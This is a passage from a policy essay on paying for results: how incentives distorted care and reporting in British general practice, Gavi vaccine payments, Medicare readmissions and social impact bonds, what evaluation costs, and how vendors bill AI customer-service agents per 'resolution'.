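Even a rough measure of teaching recovers most of the loss. Padding does more damage, and the city's best response is to halve the rate. At the full rate of 1, the provider would spend as much effort on padding as on vacancies, and the cost would use up the whole surplus.

Baker shows that contracts of this kind generally fall short of the ideal even when the provider doesn't mind risk. This problem is therefore separate from the provider's aversion to risk, which social impact bonds address by bringing in investors.

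In the simple model, nobody teaches unless the contract pays for it. In practice, salaried staff usually do some of everything, and a bonus for one task can draw them away from the others. Suppose caseworkers willingly split a 40-hour week between finding vacancies and teaching. If they are then offered a bonus for job placements, every hour of teaching costs them money, so they may stop teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of competition between tasks to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to incentives.

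### Work that British doctors weren't paid for

The Quality and Outcomes Framework is useful for studying this effect because it paid British family practices for some checks and treatments but not for others that also mattered. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that earned payment and 19 that didn't. They projected each activity's trend from the three years up to 2002–03 and compared the projection with what practices did after payments began in 2004.

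In the first year, the unpaid activities stayed close to trend overall. By the third year, unpaid measurement tasks such as blood tests were 5.6% below trend, and seven of the nine were significantly below it. Unpaid prescribing had also fallen below trend, but with much more variation.

| Activity recorded | Paid for? | 2002–03 | 2006–07 on earlier trend | 2006–07 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking status, asthma patients | Yes | 37% | 67% | 85% |
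| Cholesterol, diabetic patients | Yes | 76% | 96% | 93% |
| Cholesterol, patients with narrowed leg arteries | No | 31% | 64% | 54% |
| Blood sugar, heart disease patients | No | 53% | 96% | 86% |
| Weight, osteoarthritis patients | No | 57% | 70% | 77% |

Most of the unpaid care in the table was still improving, so "neglect" here mainly means slower progress. The projections are also demanding, because blood sugar records for heart patients had nearly doubled in two years and few practices could have kept that up until they reached 96%. Five of the 17 paid measurement tasks also ended below trend, which suggests that some of the slowdown had nothing to do with money. But general slowing doesn't easily explain why unpaid activities fell further behind their trends than paid ones did. The study had no control group that could settle the question.

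In a smaller study of 42 English practices, Campbell and colleagues (2009) reviewed patients' notes at two points before the payments began and two after. Between 2005 and 2007, the quality of aspects of care that the scheme didn't reward fell for patients with asthma or heart disease. Patients also became less likely to see the same doctor each time, which the scheme didn't reward either. Ho and colleagues describe that change as small in absolute terms.

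Payments can also improve unpaid work. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which practices improved a paid activity, such as offering advice on quitting smoking, for patients the scheme didn't cover. A nurse who gets used to asking some patients whether they smoke may start asking everyone. Across the 19 unpaid activities, the median shortfall after three years was only 1.9 percentage points, although this figure comes from the data Doran and colleagues collected and is not separate evidence.

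The large gain in smoking records has another weakness. Recording whether a patient smokes takes a few seconds, and only the practice knows whether anyone asked. Five of the six largest increases that Doran and colleagues found were in these records. Coleman (2010), in *Do financial incentives for delivering health promotion counselling work?*, concludes that the targets led doctors to record quitting advice more often but not to give more of it.

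Good practice can be hard to tell from cheating in blood pressure readings, because both can leave the same number in the record. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which readings that counted toward payment were systematically lower than those at other times of year, and were at the payment target. A doctor could get this result by measuring again after a high reading, which is often sensible. The doctor could also stop as soon as a reading met the target, which is gaming, or write down 150 when the monitor showed 154, which is fraud.

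### Vaccinations that surveys couldn't find

In 2000, Gavi, the vaccine fund, began paying governments $20 for each additional child reported to have had three doses of the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. The reports came from the countries' own administrative records.

Household surveys provide a separate count, because interviewers ask families directly. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official and surveyed coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006. The gap between them grew significantly when a country joined Gavi's payment scheme. The 51 countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, while surveys implied 7.4 million, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid $290m, but should have paid about $150m based on the survey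 figures.

The size and direction of the errors varied by country. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries overstated their gains about fourfold and another ten overstated theirs more than twofold, but eight understated theirs. In Mali and Niger, official coverage was nearly 100%, while surveyed coverage was closer to 50%.

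Gavi disputed the estimate in its *Immunisation services support ISS update*, which identified eight countries that might have received $30–40m too much. Gavi objected that the researchers had filled large gaps in the survey data with a model, mixed start-up grants with rewards, and included two countries that had never received a reward. These are serious objections, particularly to the $140m difference. But Gavi's own benchmark would tend to understate the problem, because it used World Health Organization and UNICEF estimates that rely partly on what countries report. A later analysis, the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, supports a moderate version of the original finding. It reports that the payments led 41 African countries to overestimate vaccination coverage by 5%.

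It is less clear that anyone committed fraud. Gavi found no misappropriation of money, and Stephen Lim, the study's lead researcher, said the cause of the gap was unknown. He suggested poor records in health centres, or pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets. A clerk in a rural clinic earned nothing from Gavi's $20, but a ministry that wanted the money could push for higher numbers. Each level below could pass that pressure on, which could lead to false reports even if nobody in the capital asked for them.

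When governments in Africa abolished school fees and began funding schools per pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrolment widened by roughly ten percentage points, according to the Center for Global Development. Head teachers who had collected fees now had a reason to report more children.

Both vaccination and the accuracy of reporting appear to have improved despite the false reports. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses household surveys to estimate that vaccination with these three doses rose by 8.2 percentage points in eligible countries. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.5 to 14.0 points, and the estimate covers all of Gavi's support. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* found that reporting became more accurate in nine countries that auditors visited twice between 2002 and 2005.

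Gavi suspended the payments and asked independent experts to review them. Gavi's *Update immunisation services support ISS* announced that payments would resume for all but seven countries. The experts advised basing rewards on the international estimates instead of countries' raw reports. They also wanted part of the reward to depend on the share of children vaccinated, since a country with a growing population can vaccinate more children every year without increasing that share.

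### How much did American readmissions really fall?

The records can change even if no one is trying to change them. In October 2012, under a 2010 law, Medicare began penalising hospitals if too many patients with certain conditions were readmitted within 30 days. Adjusted readmission rates fell, and many people credited the program.

Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how ill its patients are, using the diagnoses on its claims. While hospitals were preparing for the penalties, a new electronic claim format let them list more diagnoses. A heart failure patient whose claim now also mentioned diabetes and kidney disease looked sicker. The hospital's expected readmission rate rose, so its adjusted rate fell even if just as many patients came back.

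Ody, Msall and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from this change in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*. The decline in readmissions between April 2010 and September 2012 was 48% smaller when they used nine or fewer diagnoses per claim than when they used 11 or more, according to Advisory Board (2019). After they also accounted for hospitals in the program starting with higher rates than the comparison groups, the decline was statistically indistinguishable from the decline in two control samples. They conclude that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

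A writer for 3M, which sold coding software to hospitals, objected that raw readmission rates had also fallen, and faster from 2011 to 2016. Raw rates don't depend on how many diagnoses a hospital lists, so this is good evidence that fewer patients were coming back, but it doesn't show that the penalties were responsible.

None of this is evidence of gaming, since hospitals were free to use the new format and a claim that lists all of a patient's illnesses is more accurate than one that leaves some out. But an outcome payer that compared adjusted rates before and after the change would have paid for a large improvement that existed only in the claims data.

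Hospitals could also affect the measure through their choice of main diagnosis. Until October 2015, the pneumonia readmission measure excluded patients whose main diagnosis was sepsis, even if they also had pneumonia. Medicare then added some of them, along with patients who had inhaled food or fluid into their lungs. *Changes in coding of pneumonia* (2019) reports 2.3 million discharges from 2008 to 2015 under the old definition and 3.6 million under the new one. The old definition therefore left out more than a third of the discharges in the wider group, which gave hospitals plenty of room to relabel patients, whether or not they did.

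### Utah's preschool bond

Gavi's problem was in the measured results, but a payer can lose just as much money through a flattering baseline.

In 2013 Goldman Sachs and the investor J.B. Pritzker agreed to fund preschool places for low-income children in Utah. The investors would earn money for each child who had seemed likely to need special education but didn't receive it. The programme counted children as likely to need it if they scored below 70 on a picture vocabulary test. In the first group, 110 four-year-olds scored below 70, and only one of them received special education in kindergarten. The other 109 counted as successes under the contract, and the investors received about $267,000.

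Nine early-education experts who reviewed the programme for The New York Times in 2015 doubted that so many of the 110 would have needed special education. They said that even well-funded preschools had cut the use of special education by at most half, and most by 10–20%. An English vocabulary test was also a poor guide to disability, especially for children who spoke another language at home. Those children might do badly at four and catch up after a year in an English-speaking school, with or without preschool.

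The payment depended heavily on that forecast. If 20 of the 110 would otherwise have gone into special education, the preschool had prevented 19 cases, not 109, and the payment at the same price per case would have been about $47,000. Nobody knows the right number, because there was no control group.

Schools could also influence the outcome, because they decide which children receive special education. A school can lower the number by helping children early or by failing to help those who need it. There is no good evidence that Utah's schools withheld help, and the children may well have benefited from preschool. The district reported the scores and placements that the contract required, and the error was in treating a low score as a firm prediction.

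### England's Troubled Families

The Troubled Families programme had a simpler flaw. It paid for improvement without estimating how much would have happened anyway. The programme began in 2012 with £448m to help about 120,000 English families with problems such as truancy, crime, antisocial behaviour and unemployment. The government paid councils up to £4,000 per family, part when the work began and the rest when the family met certain targets. A council could claim success if children attended school more and offending fell, or if an adult left benefits for steady work.

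By May 2015 councils had claimed success for 116,654 families, about 99% of the number they had agreed to help. Ministers called these families "turned around". The national evaluation, by the consultancy Ecorys and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, appeared in October 2016. The institute compared families in the programme with similar families outside it and found no consistent evidence of a significant or systematic effect.

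Both findings can be true. Councils chose families with recent problems, many of which would have eased by themselves. A boy who had been missing school might have gone back or reached leaving age, and a parent who had lost a job might have found another. The contract counted all these changes as results, so its baseline was effectively zero. Critics also accused some councils of gaming the contract by searching their records for families that had already improved and claiming payment for them, but a council could report a high success rate without doing this.

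The evaluation could have missed a modest effect because councils' data were patchy and the follow-up was short. A more encouraging evaluation of the programme's second phase, published in 2019, found that about a year and a half to two years after joining, 1.7% of children in the programme were in care, compared with 2.5% of a matched group. The support may have done some good, but the 99% figure couldn't have shown whether it did.

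### When narrowing is what the payer wanted

A payer might answer that it introduced the metric to change what providers do. In a Harvard thesis on the British scheme, Richardson argues that doctors already divided their effort inefficiently before they were paid for performance. A well-designed contract rewards the kinds of quality they had provided too little of. If a practice stops doing a marginally useful check so that it can treat more people with high blood pressure, its patients are better off.

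Shifting effort toward a paid metric is right when the metric closely follows the result the payer wants, what the provider gives up is less valuable, and the metric is hard to raise without doing the work. Vaccination meets the first condition almost perfectly, since a child who has had three doses is protected from dangerous diseases. But Gavi paid for reported vaccinations, which could rise without more children being vaccinated. Rwanda's audited clinics made few false reports, so more of their effort to raise the numbers probably went into delivering babies and seeing children.

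*Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues, 2012) found that the better-paid activities in the Quality and Outcomes Framework weren't the ones expected to do most for patients' health. A practice that moved its effort to the better-paid activities would therefore not reliably have moved it to where it did most good.

To judge whether the trade was worthwhile, a payer also needs to know what the provider gave up. Doran and colleagues recommend monitoring activities that don't earn payment alongside those that do. They could measure the slowdown in unpaid care only because the practices' electronic records covered it. A payer that collects only the data it needs for invoices would see the paid activities improve but couldn't tell what had happened to the rest.

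## What does it cost to prove a result, and why did deals fail?

A payer has to pay someone if it wants to find out what happened to unpaid work or what would have happened without a service. These payments are part of a contract's assessment cost, and many are made before the provider has helped anyone.

Suppose the city in the earlier example wants to pay for its training by results. Its staff or consultants first have to estimate how many residents would find jobs without the training and what an extra job is worth. Lawyers then define what counts as a job and what happens if the provider or an investor wants to leave. Someone has to get permission to use tax or benefit records, and an evaluator has to design the comparison. Once the course is running, the evaluator collects data, auditors check the provider's claims, and the parties may argue about both. An hourly contract also needs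 lawyers and auditors, but checking timesheets costs much less than estimating how many people would have found jobs anyway.

### What the US Treasury pays for evaluation

Some of the clearest figures on evaluation costs come from the US federal programme created by the Social Impact Partnerships to Pay for Results Act (SIPPRA) of 2018. Congress gave the Treasury $100m to pay states and local governments for results. The Treasury's *SIPPRA Awards* lists eight projects, with up to $53.3m for results and $9.7m for independent evaluations, or 18 cents of evaluation for every dollar of possible outcome payments.

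In seven of the eight projects, the evaluation budget is almost exactly 15% of the project grant, the most the Treasury allows in its current round. These budgets therefore reflect the size of the allowance more than the cost of the work. The eighth, an anti-violence project in New York City, has an evaluation budget of $2.6m against a grant of $5.7m, or 46%.

None of this covers legal fees, the applicant's staff time, or evaluation work done before the award. A draft notice in the U.S. Treasury's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2026) estimates that each application takes 240 hours, on top of the standard federal forms. The Treasury expected 25 applicants, who would together spend 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work, competing for $10.2m. That money would fund one or two projects at the average size of earlier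 grants.

Applicants also need data that others hold. An evaluator of job training, for example, would want earnings records from federal agencies. America Forward (2026), which leads a coalition of more than 100 non-profits, complained that the Treasury would score applicants on their access to such records without telling them which records were available. It asked for ready-made data agreements that any project could use.

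A payer can save money by accepting weaker proof. The Treasury's draft lets evaluators use an 80% confidence interval instead of the usual 95%, and America Forward wanted the Treasury to consider even lower levels, partly to help rural areas with few participants. An 80% interval gives the same margin of error with about 43% as many people as a 95% interval needs. But if payment requires the whole interval to be above zero, a service with no effect will earn payment about one time in 10, instead of one in 40.

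### Why small contracts suffer most

Most of these costs hardly depend on the size of the contract. A lawyer takes about as long to define what counts as a job for 100 trainees as for 10,000. Suppose the city spends £200,000 on feasibility work, lawyers, data access and the evaluation design, plus £50 per trainee on collecting and checking results. The course still costs £2,000 per person and raises the share in work from 30% to 40%. The evaluator has a control group as large as the class.

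| Trainees | Cost of training | Assessment cost | Assessment as a share of training | Extra jobs, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £200,000 | £205,000 | 103% | 10 ± 13 |
| 500 | £1m | £225,000 | 23% | 50 ± 29 |
| 1,000 | £2m | £250,000 | 13% | 100 ± 42 |
| 10,000 | £20m | £700,000 | 4% | 1,000 ± 130 |

The smallest contract costs more to assess than to deliver, and the city still can't tell whether the course worked. Most impact bonds fall in the top two rows of the table. The £200,000 figure is invented, but any large fixed cost gives the same pattern.

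Complexity is the most common complaint about these deals, according to *Social Impact Bonds*, a review by Social Finance (Dear, Helbitz and colleagues, 2016). Social Finance accepts that complexity will hold the market back, and hopes that repeating standard designs will bring costs down. Reusing designs would spread the £200,000 over many contracts, but governments have rarely been able to reuse the terms of one British bond in another.

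### What American doctors spend on their scores

Large programs aren't always good value either. Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System raises or lowers doctors' fees according to a score that combines quality, cost and other measures. Khullar and colleagues (2021) interviewed leaders of 30 practices and estimated that taking part cost an average of $12,811 per doctor in 2019 and took about 200 hours of work per doctor each year, shared among doctors and their staff. The sample is small, and the figures rely on what practice leaders reported.

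The money may not be well spent, because the scores do not consistently identify good doctors. Bond and colleagues (2022) compared the scores of about 80,000 primary care doctors with separate measures of their patients' care. Doctors with low scores did worse than those with high scores on three of five routine checks, including breast screening, but slightly better on the other two. The low-scoring doctors' patients had more hospital admissions but fewer emergency visits.

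Nineteen percent of the low-scoring doctors ranked in the best fifth for patient outcomes, and 21% of the high-scoring doctors ranked in the worst fifth. Both figures would have been about 20% if the scores had been unrelated to outcomes. One likely reason is that doctors could choose many of the measures they reported, so a practice with a good administrator could pick flattering ones. The assessment cost money but gave Medicare very little information about whose patients did well.

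### Deals that nobody signed

High upfront costs can also stop a contract from starting. SIPPRA became law in February 2018, and the Treasury invited its first applications early in 2019. It was considering applications that October and published an agreement for one project in April 2021, according to the American Economic Association. The U.S. Treasury (2021) announced Denver's grant that September, 43 months after the law passed and more than two and a half years after the call for applications. Social Finance's *The Treasury Is About to Release $50 Million* attributes the law's muted early impact to the requirements in the first call.

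The second round opened in November 2023 with a ceiling of $47m (U.S. Treasury, 2023). The four winners listed in the U.S. Treasury's *FY2024 SIPPRA Awards* can receive at most $36.3m in total, including evaluation. One of them, Spartanburg County in South Carolina, could earn $10m for expanding a programme for families with young children. *Evaluating Spartanburg County's Expansion of the Hello Family Initiative* (Betancur, 2026) sets out the services, target outcomes and evaluation design. It appeared almost three years after the call for applications, and findings on those outcomes are still to come.

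After more than eight years, the Treasury has promised about $63m of its $100m, and it will pay most of that only if the projects succeed. The rules explain part of the delay. Projects need non-federal money at the start, and the Treasury won't pay more for an outcome than it is worth to the federal government over ten years. A project must also reduce government spending, and Nonprofit Brief points out that higher tax revenue alone doesn't meet that test. This is a problem for job training, because part of the public gain from a new job is the tax the worker pays. About a fifth of the project types listed in the law involve work or training, but the Treasury has funded only one such project.

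Britain's Life Chances Fund probably also lost projects before they started. In July 2018, Carter and colleagues counted about 26 planned bonds from two of its three rounds, with others still in development. The fund eventually supported 29. Unless the remaining round produced only about three, some of the planned bonds never began. Each bond needed a local commissioner, a provider and usually an investor to agree at the same time, so any one of them could end the deal by withdrawing.

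An estimate of assessment costs based only on signed contracts is too low because it leaves out the work that went into abandoned deals.

### Rikers Island

The first American social impact bond reached a result, which showed that the service didn't work. From 2013 New York City offered a group therapy programme to 16- to 18-year-olds in its Rikers Island jail. It aimed to improve their decision-making and sense of personal responsibility so that fewer would return to jail. Two charities, the Osborne Association and Friends of Island Academy, ran the sessions, and the research organisation MDRC managed the project. According to WNYC's *Social Impact Bond Shows No Impact* (2015), about 1,700 teenagers took part.

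Goldman Sachs agreed to lend MDRC up to $9.6m. Bloomberg Philanthropies, the charity of Michael Bloomberg, then the city's mayor, guaranteed most of the loan. The city would pay only if young people spent at least 10% less time back in jail. *Rikers Island*, a summary of the original terms, puts the city's maximum payment at $11.7m. The deal ended a year early, so the sums at stake were smaller than planned.

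| | As planned | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's loan | $9.6m | $7.2m |
| Bloomberg Philanthropies' guarantee | $7.2m | $6m |
| Goldman's loss if the therapy failed | $2.4m | $1.2m |
| City's payment for results | up to $11.7m | nothing |

The programme was meant for everyone of the right age, so the evaluator, the Vera Institute of Justice, couldn't assign places by lottery. Instead, it compared teenagers who entered the jail in 2013 with similar ones who had entered between 2006 and 2010, and counted the days each group spent in jail over the following year. Policing and crime had changed between those periods, so Vera also tracked 19-year-olds, who were too old for the programme.

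The Vera Institute of Justice's *New Study Evaluates Program Financed by the Nation’s First Social-Impact Bond* (2016) reports no statistically significant change in jail days after this adjustment. The 19-year-olds followed a similar trend to the younger group. A historical comparison can be misleading if something affected only one age group, but there was no sign of an improvement close to 10%.

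The contract let Goldman stop after three years. Bond Case Briefs' *Are Governments Paying for Failure With Social Impact Bonds* (2015) reports that Goldman used this option soon after seeing the preliminary results, and the programme closed on 31 August 2015.

### Was Rikers a failure?

Goldman Sachs, the investor, argues in *What We Learned From the Nation's First Social Impact Bond* that the financing succeeded because it kept the risk away from taxpayers. Vera also concluded that the funding mechanism "operated as intended", and Dear and colleagues agree. Under an ordinary contract, the city would have paid for three years of therapy that did nothing, and might have kept paying without ever finding out.

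By June 2016, according to Dear and colleagues, 21 of the 22 bonds with performance data showed positive outcomes. Bonds are supposed to let governments try uncertain services at someone else's risk, so we would expect more failures than that. The Rikers deal also deserves credit because it had a demanding target and an outside evaluator, and the parties published a bad result.

Critics of the deal focus on who paid for it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *What We Learned from the Failure* notes that the charity's guarantee covered 83% of the loan, and expresses doubt that the experiment taught enough to make up for its failure. The Nation's *Goldman Sachs and Bloomberg Philanthropies’ Investment in Prison Reform Failed* describes the deal as an ordinary partnership between government and charities, except that the funder might earn a premium.

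We can judge the bond itself by comparing it with a grant. Bloomberg Philanthropies could have given the city $7.2m for the therapy and had Vera evaluate it. The city would still have lost nothing on the service, and the charity would have lost $1.2m more. Goldman's involvement covered that $1.2m, but it also added an investor with a strong reason to leave once the results were in. In exchange, the city had agreed to pay up to $2.1m more than the full loan if the therapy worked.

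That may be a fair price for insurance, so I think the contract was a modest success for the city, although the service failed the teenagers. But the deal is poor evidence that private investors will back untested services, because a charity took five sixths of the loss.

### England's probation contracts

At Rikers the service failed but the contract worked, whereas in England and Wales the probation contracts themselves failed. The Ministry of Justice's Transforming Rehabilitation reform, which had ended the Peterborough bond early, split the probation service between a public body, which kept the high-risk offenders, and 21 new companies, which took on everyone else. Eight suppliers, most of them private, took over these companies in February 2015 on contracts that were to run until 2021–22.

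The companies earned fees for specified activities, such as running an accredited course that a court had ordered. They also gained or lost money depending on how many offenders committed new crimes. These payments for results made up 18% of the maximum projected payments, rising from 6% in the first full year to 28% in 2020–21, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to Community Rehabilitation Company contracts*.

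The fees were the first part of the probation contracts to fail. The National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) found that the Ministry of Justice had tested its plans against a 2% fall in the amount of paid work. Two years in, the probation companies had between 16% and 48% less of it than expected, partly because courts were handing down fewer community sentences. The ministry had also assumed that 20% of the companies' costs were fixed, but the companies later reported an average of 77%.

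Suppose a company expects £107 in fees and £100 in costs, which is about the profit margin that bidders had planned on, and then loses 30% of its work. Its income drops to £75. If 20% of its costs are fixed, it can cut total costs to £76 and nearly break even. If 77% are fixed, total costs fall only to £93, and it loses £18.

Payment by results added to the strain. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so the companies had to pay for rehabilitation long before they could earn anything from it. For one common type of court order, the ministry paid no separate fee and expected companies to recover the cost through lower reoffending. Inspectors found that this work was poor.

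Reoffending also depends on housing, drug treatment and other services that the companies didn't control. Between 2011 and March 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each. Based on the first annual results, the companies owed £9.3m. The ministry put off collecting the money, then changed the baselines and paid the companies £4.9m instead.

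The ministry had few ways to respond when the service got worse. It had kept the contracts vague so that companies could innovate, and hadn't specified clearly enough how often staff should see offenders. Many offenders had contact with staff only by telephone. A government can't suspend the supervision of offenders while it looks for a better contractor, as a city could with a failing training course.

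By March 2018 the companies expected to lose £294m over the life of the contracts, having bid in the hope of a £269m profit. The ministry decided to end the contracts 14 months early, in December 2020. It agreed to pay at least £467m more than the original terms required, including £171m to end them. One supplier, Working Links, collapsed in February 2019 anyway. The ministry's total bill was still £2.3bn instead of the planned £3.7bn, but it got much less work for the money.

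The ministry could have learned some of this from pilots, but it abandoned those planned in the community and ended two in prisons early to get on with the procurement. Clinks (2019), which reported on a later parliamentary inquiry, says ministers wanted the contracts signed before the 2015 election. In May 2019 the government announced that the public probation service would take over all offender management, according to *Early Message to New Justice Secretary* (2019).

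Paying for results doesn't explain all of this. A contract that paid only for activities would also have suffered from the fall in work and the mistake about fixed costs. But the National Audit Office also judged that payment by results didn't suit probation. The ministry could identify the offenders and had baseline data, but it couldn't say how much of any change was due to the companies, and it couldn't tolerate failure.

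### Technology contracts that agencies never used

American federal agencies could once buy computer systems on similar terms, which is the closest precedent for buying AI by results. Under a share-in-savings contract, the vendor pays to build a system and then receives part of the money the system saves. A 2002 law authorised these contracts for information technology. Route Fifty's *Agencies warm up to share-in-savings deals* (2004) describes officials looking for projects that would pay for themselves within two years.

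GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2005) reports that agencies used an online tool to run 219 analyses of possible projects. Fifteen looked promising, but none led to a contract. The six experienced vendors the government had approved never received an order, and only 21 federal buyers had taken the two-day training course.

Bureaucratic delay is part of the explanation. The regulations were due in September 2003 and still weren't final in July 2005, so cautious officials waited. The other obstacles would have remained even with perfect regulations.

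The hardest part was setting the baseline. To share savings, both sides have to agree on what the old system costs, and many agencies didn't know. Saved time caused particular trouble. If new software saves each of 200 clerks half an hour a day, the agency gains 100 hours of work a day, but its payroll stays the same unless it employs fewer people. If it keeps all the clerks, it owes the vendor a share of money it hasn't saved. Buyers of AI systems that speed up office work face the same difficulty.

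Vendors also wanted a return that matched their risk. Officials thought a project needed to save at least three dollars for each dollar invested. The agency that runs shops on military bases twice asked vendors about replacing its checkout systems on these terms. Base closures were likely, so the vendors wanted the agency to guarantee a minimum number of replacements. The agency wouldn't, and no deal followed.

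Agencies also still had to find money up front, because they might owe the vendor a large sum if they cancelled a project and had to fund at least part of that liability from the start. An agency that had the funds could buy the system instead and keep all the savings. The tax service came to this conclusion about a system for issuing taxpayer numbers, and ordered it for $2.8m under an existing contract.

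Congress let the authority lapse in September 2005, and officials withdrew the draft regulations the following January. According to GAO's *Contract Management*, the official in charge said that financing new technology this way cost more than paying for it directly.

Nobody signed a contract, so the episode can't show how well such contracts would have performed. Companies had used them successfully, although GAO's *Contract Management* (2003) found that some private buyers paid part of the vendor's costs even if no savings appeared. Federal agencies also used similar contracts to make their buildings more energy-efficient, and consumption fell. Energy bills gave both sides a baseline for measuring savings, which agencies buying software usually lacked. GAO still warned that private finance for the energy projects could cost more than public money and that the savings might not cover the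 costs.

### Britain expands while America runs down its fund

The third funding round under SIPPRA, the US federal law that funds pay-for-results projects, offers up to $11.8m, including $1.6m for evaluations. Applications open on 9 December 2026 and close on 6 April 2027. America Forward calls it the final round, and the Treasury can't commit SIPPRA money after February 2028. States and cities can still sign their own contracts, but without this federal money unless Congress provides more.

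The Treasury has tried to make the last round easier. Applicants can now describe how they will choose their partners instead of naming them all, and the Treasury has rewritten its evaluation rules in simpler language. It has also gone back to valuing outcomes by their effect on the federal budget, after trying a broader comparison of costs and benefits in the second round.

Britain is putting £500m into its Better Futures Fund. Better Society Capital, which supports the fund, describes such partnerships as a way to transform public services. The fund has published no results yet, so the case for it depends on the earlier programmes.

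The new fund's size won't by itself make its contracts cheap to assess. Outcome payments in the Life Chances Fund averaged about £4.3m per project. At that average, £500m would pay for roughly 115 projects, each with its own lawyers, data agreements and baseline. The new fund aims to reach 200,000 children, which works out at £2,500 each. A project for 100 children would have £250,000 to spend, little more than the assessment cost of the smallest contract in the table above. Larger contracts, shared definitions and a single data agreement for all the projects would help. The government could also evaluate several similar projects together, which would give it a more precise answer for less money than 115 separate studies.

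## How are AI services sold on results today?

Proving what a small training contract achieved can cost more than the training. An AI company that charges a dollar to answer a customer's question likewise can't pay an evaluator to check whether the answer helped. Vendors instead write a rule that software can apply to the record of each conversation at almost no cost. They then have to deliver only what the rule counts.

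### Seats, tokens, tasks and results

Business software companies have usually charged per seat, a fixed monthly fee for each employee who uses the product. That works badly when AI does the work and fewer employees open the software. Charging per token, a fragment of text that a language model reads or writes, ties the bill to the vendor's computing costs, but buyers find the bill hard to predict. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026), an AI agent that works through a task in many steps uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, and the same task can take 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another.

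Charging for each action the agent takes has a similar problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* points out that the software running an agent adds retries and checks that the developer didn't write, so the customer can't know beforehand how many actions the agent will take.

Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* distinguishes charging for consumption, for a completed task and for a successful outcome. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers several pricing options for its Agentforce agents. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* lists $125 a month for each employee who uses the agents, $2 for each customer conversation, and $500 for 100,000 credits. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) sets a standard action at 20 credits, or 10 cents, and a resolution by its Help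 Agent at 400 credits, or $2. A resolution is a conversation that counts under the contract as settled without a human.

The table applies the three customer-facing prices to 10,000 conversations a month.

| Salesforce charges for | 7,000 resolved, 3 actions each | 7,000 resolved, 20 actions each | 4,000 resolved, 3 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action, at $0.10 | $3,000 | $20,000 | $3,000 |
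| Each conversation, at $2 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Each resolution, at $2 | $14,000 | $14,000 | $8,000 |

Only per-resolution pricing lowers the buyer's bill when the agent does badly. But a company whose customers mostly ask simple questions would pay nearly five times as much under per-resolution pricing as under per-action pricing. If the agent resolves 70% of conversations, the two cost the same at 14 actions per conversation. That number is somewhat lower once the buyer includes data queries, which Salesforce meters separately under the credit system.

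### Does Fin charge when the customer stops replying?

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, launched its customer service agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. Stripe, which handles Fin's billing, has published conflicting accounts of what counts as a resolution. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says Fin charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Another Stripe page says Fin also charges when the customer doesn't ask for more help.

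Fin's pricing page defines two kinds of resolution. In a "confirmed resolution", the customer writes something like "that helped". In an "assumed resolution", the customer leaves without asking for more and stays silent for 24 hours after an answer. According to the page, the buyer pays $0.99 even when a customer leaves out of frustration, unless the software detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person.

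Some of the rules also protect the buyer. Fin doesn't charge if its last message was a question that the customer ignored, and it deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. It charges at most once per conversation.

But Fin's buyers now pay for more than resolutions. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* describes a shift to charging for "outcomes", under which the buyer also pays $0.99 when the agent completes a set procedure that ends by handing the customer to a human. For sales conversations, Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a charge of $9.99 when the agent classifies a prospect as meeting the buyer's criteria and $0.99 when it classifies one as not meeting them. Sher also describes an exception to Fin's promise not to charge when a customer asks for a person. If the buyer has set the agent to collect details first, and the customer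 gives up at that point, the conversation still counts as resolved.

### The same conversation under four contracts

The other large vendors count resolutions differently. This table shows whether each would charge for a customer service conversation.

| After the AI answers, the customer | Fin | Salesforce | HubSpot | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it helped | Yes | Yes | Yes | If its model agrees |
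| Leaves silently after a wrong answer | Yes, after 24 hours | Yes, after 2 hours | Yes, after 72 hours | If its model thinks the request was met |
| Asks for a person | Usually no | Usually no | No | No |
| Returns to the chat next day and asks for a person | Deducts the charge | Yes | No | No |
| Does the same a week later | Deducts the charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows follow from the vendors' time limits. Salesforce's is the shortest. Prasad Raje, a senior vice president, told Martin that a Help Agent conversation counts as resolved if it meets three conditions:

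1. The customer and the agent have exchanged at least two turns of messages.
2. The customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative.
3. Either the conversation ends without the customer going to a human, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

If the customer says nothing more, the session ends after two hours for messages or ten minutes for a phone call, and Salesforce charges $2. Salesforce said at launch that it would not charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's definition that is true only of customers who say they are unhappy. When asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves.

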